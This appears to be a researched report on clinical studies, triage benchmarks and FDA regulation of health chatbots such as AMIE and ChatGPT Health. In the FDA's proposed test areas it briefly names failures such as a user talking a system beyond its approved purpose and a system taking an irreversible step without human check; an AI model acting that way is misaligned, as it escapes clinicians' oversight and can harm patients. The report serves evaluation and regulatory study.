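Google let its system, AMIE, talk to patients directly while a doctor watched, whereas at Penda the model's advice went through a clinician. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked follow-up questions, summarized what it had understood, and suggested possible diagnoses for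 the patient to discuss with the doctor. The doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

One of seven physicians supervised each chat live on a video call, with the patient's screen shared. The supervisor had to stop the chat if:

- there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else;
- the chat caused the patient significant distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
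- the patient asked to stop.

Afterward the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers also paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working.

The study left out many of the patients who would be hardest for a chatbot to handle safely. Staff excluded people who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint, though such patients would often use a chatbot on general release. Participants also had to be adults, speak English as their primary language and have a laptop or desktop computer. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Screening missed two people whose pregnancy-related or mental health concern emerged during the chat and differed from the reason on their appointment.

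Of 114 people who started the chat, 100 completed it, and 98 of those saw the doctor as planned. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but with only 100 completed, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study did not test how AMIE handles a real emergency.

Supervisors did step in with remarks three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. An unsupervised chatbot would have to check for emergencies and explain when to seek emergency care itself, so the safety result applies to AMIE with a doctor watching.

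### Where the doctors did better

Eight weeks after each visit, physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's record to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases. It was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 75% of cases and was the first in 56%.

These figures may be somewhat too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested mostly on the judgment of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list beforehand. If the list influenced the clinician, the final diagnosis would agree with AMIE more often, whether or not AMIE was right.

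Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The comparison covered only 98 patients, so this does not prove the two were equally good. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

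Both sides had advantages in the comparison. The clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. This may explain why AMIE considered more possible diagnoses and proposed less practical plans. For the ratings, the researchers shortened AMIE's lists, which were usually longer, to match the clinicians'. This hid one of AMIE's weaknesses, because a doctor who orders a test for every possibility on a long list takes up the patient's time and money.

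In 33 of 44 survey responses (75%), clinicians who had read the transcript said it helped them prepare. In another 16 responses, the clinician had not had a chance to read it. Patients' attitudes toward AI improved after the chat, but fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Patients also rated the conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies.

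*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. The headline of Google's announcement, Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, is stronger than the study's design supports. In interviews, patients and doctors described better conversations, but the study had no comparison group of similar patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE first.

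### The randomized study with Included Health

Google's next study will have that comparison group. Google announced it in February with Included Health, a US company that provides care remotely (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). They planned to recruit consenting patients across the country for a randomized controlled trial comparing Google's AI with standard clinical practice. The study still needed ethics board approval at the time.

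By June, Google had launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*). Google has not yet reported results. Neither announcement gave the number of patients or the main outcome, which will largely determine how much the study can prove. A few hundred patients would be enough to compare satisfaction or consultation times, but the Penda trial shows that even tens of thousands might be too few to compare serious harms.

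### What each design can establish

| Study | Comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians without the tool | Whether clinicians' notes contain fewer errors | Whether patients are healthier |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians without the tool | Whether the tool has a large effect on patients within 14 days | Small benefits, rare harms and later effects |
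| Brodeur and colleagues | No patients without AMIE | Whether a clinic can run the system under close supervision | Whether visits go better, and whether it is safe unsupervised |
| Included Health study | Standard care | Whether AI changes the outcomes it measures | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

All the published results are for models that newer ones had replaced before the main papers came out in 2026. The Penda trial used GPT-4o. Within a month of the trial's last enrollment, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored more than twice as high on HealthBench. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, and halfway through the study the researchers switched from the Pro version to the faster Flash because responses were slow. In August 2026 Google described a version of AMIE that holds video consultations and guides patients through a physical exam, but had tested it only with actors.

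Agweyu and colleagues therefore regard their results as a snapshot of one period. Newer models would probably give better advice, though a hospital can't assume a new version will be safer in every respect. And better advice helps only if clinicians act on it. In 2025 Penda halved the share of visits with unresolved red alerts through coaching and faster software, without changing the model.

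## What do independent tests of health chatbots find?

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice at home have no clinician to catch its mistakes, as patients at Penda and in Boston did. Independent researchers have found that health chatbots sometimes miss emergencies, and that people using them often reach worse answers than the model gives on its own. But the error rates they find depend heavily on how they word the questions and score the answers.

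### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its product for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing its triage, or advice on how urgently a person needs care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 cases in 21 areas of medicine. Each case had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes.

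The researchers sent each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The patient was either Black or white, and either a man or a woman. Some variants mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance, and some included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that the problem wasn't serious.

Every message asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters:

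- A: monitor the problem at home;
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks;
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours;
- D: go to the emergency room now.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the correct letter for each vignette. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighboring letters, and the main results come from the other half. ChatGPT Health chose correctly in 93% of responses where the answer was B and 77% where it was C, but only 35% where it was A and 48% where it was D. When it got A wrong, it mostly recommended an unnecessary doctor's appointment, and it never sent the patient to the emergency room. In the other 52% of responses to D, the emergency cases (33 of 64), it under-triaged, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

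The misleading remarks made a difference only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers, where they raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and sex had no significant effect, but there were too few emergencies and other urgent cases to rule out an under-triage rate 14 percentage points higher for Black patients.

### Two patients behind the 52%

The 64 responses came from four vignettes about two patients. One was a 36-year-old whose asthma attack had continued for 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early ketoacidosis, a condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the results for each vignette in their supplement:

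| Vignette | Responses under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health pointed out that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of inadequate breathing, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It often noted in its explanations that the patient could speak in full sentences.

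The under-triage rate was 88% for the asthma patient and 16% for the diabetic patient, so the study's overall rate depended on which cases it included. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses to these cases. The under-triage rate for the original and added emergencies combined was 17%. None of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, because the team didn't choose the cases to represent the emergencies that users have.

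The same reviewer objected that the 960 responses were not really 960 separate tests, since the variants rarely changed the answer. The criticism is fair, as the file of reviews and replies for Ramaswamy and colleagues' study shows. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT Health, as it stood in January, repeatedly gave poor advice about one kind of asthma attack, but weak evidence about emergencies in general. Mount Sinai's announcement of the results, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), gave the "more than half" figure without mentioning that it came from four vignettes.

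### Unpredictable suicide-crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the US suicide and crisis lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Each scenario had two versions, making 14 vignettes, and each vignette had 16 variants. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes, and in 41 of the 224 responses.

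In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results, even though normal results do not make an overdose less likely. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often when the message included results (16 times) than when it did not (7 times).

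Mount Sinai described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", because the banner appeared more reliably for some lower-risk patients. The full counts only weakly support this. The banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 24% for those with active thoughts but no method, and 6% for those with only passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. With seven scenarios, the safer conclusion is that the banner was unpredictable, which is itself a problem in a safety feature. The researchers counted only the banners, not the advice in the replies. In the pills case, every reply recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one of the two answers the physicians had accepted as correct.

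Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot these errors. ChatGPT Health gave an average confidence of 79% when its triage was right and 76% when it was wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 cases and rated their confidence as high in all of them.

### OpenAI's response

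OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT do not usually unfold that way. According to Medical Economics, the company welcomed research on AI in health care but argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations where patients answer follow-up questions. It also said only a limited number of users had access, and that it was still improving the product's safety before a wider release.

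The first objection has some merit, because the researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. But that does not show that the product does better without this format. OpenAI could have made a stronger case by publishing triage results from the longer conversations it had in mind.

### How the answer format changes the score

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the test format affects scores. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the developers' programming interfaces. Their results therefore show how much the format can change a score, but not how ChatGPT Health would have scored in a different format.

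The original prompt required the model to choose A, B, C or D and state its confidence, relying only on the message and without first asking questions. A doctor on the phone would rarely work under those rules. If a patient's breathing was getting worse, the doctor might give advice that no single letter can express, such as "go to urgent care today, and call an ambulance if you can't finish a sentence".

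In their first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote an asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency room in 0 of 25 runs, GPT-5.2 in 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 6. When they could answer freely, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-style format and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free answers.

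An early version of the paper concluded that natural interaction fixes the models' triage. But AI models had generated the scenarios under a physician's direction, and the comparison changed both the instructions and the answer format. For the second experiment, the team gave six models Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes in four formats, using the basic variant with no misleading remarks or obstacles to care. A physician checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the original facts and urgency.

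| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Overall accuracy | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text did slightly worse, and the researchers withdrew their earlier claim. They attribute the result to the two AI judges having to convert each free-text answer into a letter. When given only the symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically wrote that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored many of these answers as a C. In the patient-style free-text format, every emergency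 the judges marked as under-triaged was a C. The scale has no letter for "today", which falls between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours".

About 60% of the free-form answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question, but the test ended before the patient could reply. A physician who co-authored the study rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, which is weak evidence because it is one co-author's opinion of a small sample. The models also wrote a new answer in each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in scoring from a change in the advice. Someone told to be seen "today" is more likely to wait until evening than someone told to go "now".

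The format explains only part of ChatGPT Health's result. In the basic variants, it under-triaged just one of the four emergency vignettes, and its overall accuracy was 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%. The 52% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the percentages in the table. But the emergency it missed was asthma with test results, and the six models chose the emergency room for that vignette in all 12 runs. They were given exactly the same prompt, so the format can't explain this difference. ChatGPT Health was running on a small version of GPT-5, which may have contributed.

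The correct answer is less clear for the asthma vignette that gives only symptoms. The six models chose the emergency room in 4 of 12 runs, but the physician who reviewed their answers doubted that sending the patient there was the only defensible advice. Some of the measured error may therefore reflect disagreement between doctors.

A product's hidden instructions can also change its score. When the team told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and separate how serious a condition is from how urgent it is, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest accuracy in the study, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 66.7%. These were single runs, but they show why a deployer should repeat safety tests after rewriting a prompt.

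Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash of 8 and Grok 4.1 of 11. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the lower rates do not prove that the models have improved.

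### What happened when the public used chatbots

In all these tests, researchers or models wrote the messages. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to write them. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned each to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the comparison group, searched the web or went straight to a trusted site.

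Participants read scenarios about an ill person, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the comparison group but were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

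A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out important symptoms. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16, the user began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Users also left useful suggestions from the models out of their final answers. They named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, so they must have omitted the useful suggestion in at least half of the conversations that contained one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

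Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Bean said that the user sent to the emergency room had written "the worst headache I've ever had". A doctor would have asked the other user how bad the pain was.

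Neither of two common substitutes for human testing predicted these failures. On licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. When the researchers had another model play the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for real people, and their scores on individual scenarios predicted real users' scores poorly. This is a reason to be cautious about any benchmark built on synthetic conversations, including most of HealthBench.

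OpenAI told Riddle that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. The data come from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. But more medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, because the older models already identified a relevant condition in almost every scenario when given the full facts. The study is also limited because its participants were not ill. Real patients know their symptoms better than someone working from a script, but they may be frightened or confused.

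Doctors draw different conclusions for patients. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advises against using public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing". Bean and colleagues' results do not contradict Wachter, because their comparison group had the internet rather than no help. But the results suggest that in 2024 a chatbot was no improvement on a web search for someone with access to both.

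### Severe harm in advice to doctors

Doctors can describe a patient more precisely than most members of the public, but they also ask harder questions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect patients. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for their likely benefit and harm. A model could cause harm by recommending a dangerous action or by omitting an important one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

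In the updated results, which include tests from May and June 2026, advice from the models could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

These percentages assume that a doctor does exactly what the model recommends and nothing else. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the reply implied it without stating it. The results are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how many patients would be harmed. The comparison also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for complete recommendations, general-purpose models improved, but specialized clinical tools that search medical sources got worse. The specialized tools still did better overall.

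Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Their plans were better when they had access to GPT-5.4, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left out its good recommendations. Penda's clinicians and Bean's participants had also failed to use good advice on their screens.

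### What comparable tests would have to report

OpenAI reports that 99.6% of conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians were safe and accurate, while Mount Sinai found a 52% under-triage rate for ChatGPT Health. These are different products, but a single product could have both a high overall safety rate and a high under-triage rate. If 50 of 10,000 conversations concern an emergency, and the chatbot under-triages half of them but makes no other errors, 99.75% of its conversations are safe.

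A developer should report results for emergencies separately, state how many it tested and describe each serious failure. It should also explain who chose the conversations and whether the same experts helped train the model. An outside tester should explain how it chose its cases and state the number of distinct cases next to the number of responses. For example, readers would have learned much more from "33 of 64 responses, from four vignettes about two patients" than from "52% of emergencies".

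Both need to name the exact product, version and test dates. Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into clinical products by hand. Wherever they could compare the results with those from the programming interface, the scores from the products were lower, though they ran the tests at different times.

Both should also publish their prompts and scoring rules, including how they score "be seen today", and report how often graders disagree. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing the same cases with both free-text answers and a forced choice of letter, and separating cases that include test results from those that give only symptoms. They would also let the model ask questions, with the patient's answers written in advance so that every model gets the same information. These changes would make triage tests fairer, but the tests would still miss the problems Bean and colleagues found,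 so a product for the public also needs a trial with ordinary users.

OpenAI could start with the vignettes and ChatGPT Health responses that Mount Sinai has published, and the patient-style rewrites published by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. It could run the current ChatGPT Health on all 16 variants in all four formats and have independent physicians grade the free-text answers. This could show how much the format affects ChatGPT Health and whether it still under-triages the asthma patient.

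## When does a health chatbot become a regulated medical device?

In the United States, a health chatbot becomes a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless one of Congress's exclusions for software applies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, can then require evidence of safety and effectiveness before the product goes on sale. Most chatbots that people ask about their health have never gone through this process.

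### The US test, step by step

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The definition covers software, and whether a product meets it depends on the product's intended use.

Under FDA regulations, intent means the objective intent of the company responsible for the product. The agency can infer it from labels, advertisements, statements by company representatives and the way the product is designed and sold. A disclaimer is therefore only one piece of evidence. If a company's terms of use rule out diagnosis but its advertisements invite people to find out whether a mole is cancerous, the FDA can rely on the advertisements. The outcome is less clear when a company advertises no medical purpose but knows that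 many of its users ask for diagnoses.

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including hospital billing systems, most electronic records and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided that it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or instruments such as an electrocardiograph.
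2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

For example, software that reads a patient's notes, suggests a different blood pressure drug to the doctor and shows the relevant guideline could meet all four criteria for not being regulated as a device. If it also interpreted the patient's heart tracing, that function would be a device.

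The exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals, so software that gives patients the same advice falls outside it, even if it shows the same sources. A doctor can check a suggested drug against the guideline and the patient's kidney function, but most patients can't. A health chatbot for patients counts as a device only if it meets the basic definition. One that only explains what high blood pressure is, as a medical encyclopedia would, does not meet it.

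### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA issued new versions of two guidance documents, *Clinical Decision Support Software* and *General Wellness*.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support treated software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation as a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software had to offer a list of options, even when only one made medical sense. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the software is still legally a device, and a future FDA could reverse the policy without a change in the law.

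The agency still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. A doctor with a suspected stroke patient has minutes to act and can't be expected to study the basis for a recommendation first.

The wellness guidance is now more lenient toward products such as wristbands that estimate blood pressure or blood sugar without piercing the skin. Makers can avoid device requirements if they sell these products only for purposes such as fitness or sleep, and not for diagnosing a disease or guiding treatment. AI features can benefit from the same approach. In 2024 the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that the FDA had loosened its wellness limits but had not changed how it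 regulates AI software that counts as a device.

### Three products under the same test

ChatGPT Health advises patients, so the exclusion for clinicians' software doesn't cover it, and whether it is a medical device depends on its intended use. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment and presents it as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments. These tasks are close to patient education. But in Mount Sinai's test, ChatGPT Health told a patient with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. An app sold to give that advice would very likely be a medical device.

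MedTech Dive reports that consumer chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. A small company that sells an asthma triage app may have to prove that the app works, while a general chatbot can give the same advice to far more people without review, as long as its maker does not promote it for that purpose. This is the weakest point of a test based on intended use, because the advice carries the same risk to a patient however the product is marketed.

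ChatGPT for Clinicians is more likely to qualify for the exclusion, but the FDA assesses each function of a product separately. Summarizing a guideline qualifies easily. Suggesting diagnoses from a doctor's notes can also qualify if the doctor can check the reasoning. The product's citations help, but they show only where a general rule comes from. The doctor also needs to see why the rule applies to this patient, and a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. If OpenAI promoted the product for reading X-rays or choosing a stroke treatment, those functions would fall outside the exclusion.

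When a hospital or software company builds a tool on a developer's programming interface, the builder decides the tool's purpose. A tool that drafts discharge summaries is probably not a device, because it only documents care. If the builder adds suggested diagnoses, the four criteria apply. If the tool also monitors vital signs and sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that function is a device. All three versions could use the same model. The company that sells the finished tool must meet device rules, even if it knows little about how the developer trained the model.

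Friedman told MedTech Dive that no one really wants to be the test case, so most generative AI companies stay close to the edge of what the FDA regulates, with products such as administrative tools, until the agency clarifies what evidence it wants.

### The FDA's proposed grid of risk

On 18 August 2026, the FDA took a step toward clarifying when health chatbots are regulated as medical devices by publishing a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas.

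The paper proposes to judge each function on two axes. One is how independently it acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone to do something and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting entirely on its own. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, gives several of the agency's examples:

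| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction to raise an insulin dose would not make it less directive. Functions for patients might count as higher risk because patients can't check the output. The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that starts with general facts about asthma can end with advice to stay at home. Sending everyone to the emergency room would also count as a harm, so a developer could not pass just by making its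 chatbot more cautious.

The grid would help a company decide how much evidence to collect, but not whether its product is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA's paper leaves that question open. The FDA's paper also does not explain how the grid relates to the existing device classes, which run from Class I for low risk to Class III for high risk. The omission matters to anyone planning a product because a device's class affects how a company gets it to market.

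### Testing devices the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating generative AI, because the range of possible questions and answers is too large to test in full. The approach resembles medical training, in which schools and licensing bodies sample students' knowledge, supervise their early practice and keep assessing them afterward.

The process would start with benchmarking in ten areas, which the paper sorts into four groups:

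| Group | Areas tested | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within its purpose; admitting uncertainty | A user talks the system into giving advice outside its approved purpose |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | The system doesn't adjust a dose for a child's weight |
| Generalizability | Consistency; performance across groups of patients | Rewording the same question changes the advice |
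| Agentic skills | Planning and using tools safely | The system takes an irreversible step without a human check |

Companies would test the finished product as customers will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", in the FDA's words. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that companies would have to set their methods, rubrics and passing scores in advance, which would prevent them from running several tests and choosing the most flattering one.

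The answers could be graded by people or by an AI model, but either would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. OpenAI's published tests would have trouble meeting this standard if the company submitted its own product, because physicians it selected wrote the HealthBench rubrics and its own models applied them. The FDA is also wary of public benchmarks because a model may have seen the questions in training, top scores may bunch together, and the cases may not represent real patients.

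Good benchmark results would not always be enough. The paper describes five further ways to test a device, which expose patients to increasing risk:

- running it on past patients' data;
- running it alongside real care with its output hidden, known as shadow deployment;
- having trained actors consult it;
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases;
- conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial.

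Google's study of AMIE with actors and the randomized trial at Penda Health are examples of the third and fifth methods. Not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. The agency asks for advice on sample sizes, which are hard to set. Even the Penda trial was too small to show whether its tool helped patients.

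Once a chatbot is on sale, its maker could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for such monitoring. Innolitics argues strongly that it should, because a study before launch covers only one version of a model and one group of patients, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company.

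The argument is persuasive for a device that recommends hydrocortisone. It is weaker for one that adjusts insulin, because monitoring finds a dangerous error only after patients have been exposed to it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that much will change. The FDA has offered this kind of trade before and, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also thinks some of the controls after sale may require new legal powers, and that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for the verification and validation device makers already do. More fundamentally, the paper does not explain how a company should specify what a system with such varied outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, the company has no sound basis for setting a passing score.

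### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and the advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One of the most detailed published responses is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber drew on feedback from foundation model developers, device makers and hospitals, so its letter gives some indication of what AI developers want, though mixed with the views of other businesses.

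The Chamber supports the two axes but wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device at all before placing it on the grid. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise describe similar products differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries. If a slight change in wording moved a product into a category with much heavier requirements, companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

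The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that a function carries higher risk because patients use it, which is more debatable. A tool that prepares questions for next month's appointment is safer than one that changes a drug dose today. But in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public often failed to tell a chatbot the important symptoms or to act on its useful suggestions. That is a good reason for the FDA to presume higher risk and let companies rebut the presumption with evidence from ordinary users.

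The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. It wants companies to show how a device performs on each task. *InclusionMed* found that leading models did far better at communicating with patients than at medical calculations, which supports the Chamber's position. But the FDA's ten areas already separate many of these skills, so the two sides may disagree less than the Chamber's wording suggests.

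Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to bear responsibility for safety and performance. Some patient advocates would go further than the paper. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even when nobody markets them for health. Such oversight would close the gap that lets ChatGPT Health avoid review, but Congress might have to change the law first, because the current definition of a device depends on intended use.

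Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has the authority to oversee devices that perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors, so the more closely a device test resembles a licensing exam, the more likely someone is to challenge the FDA for regulating the practice of medicine.

### Whether the FDA has authorized one

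In the months after the discussion paper, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none enabled by generative AI. Yet in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes software, which the company says uses "patient-facing large language models".

The FDA cleared UpDoc's product on 23 December 2025, less than three months after receiving the application, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. To get 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. UpDoc compared its product with d-Nav, a system that calculates insulin doses.

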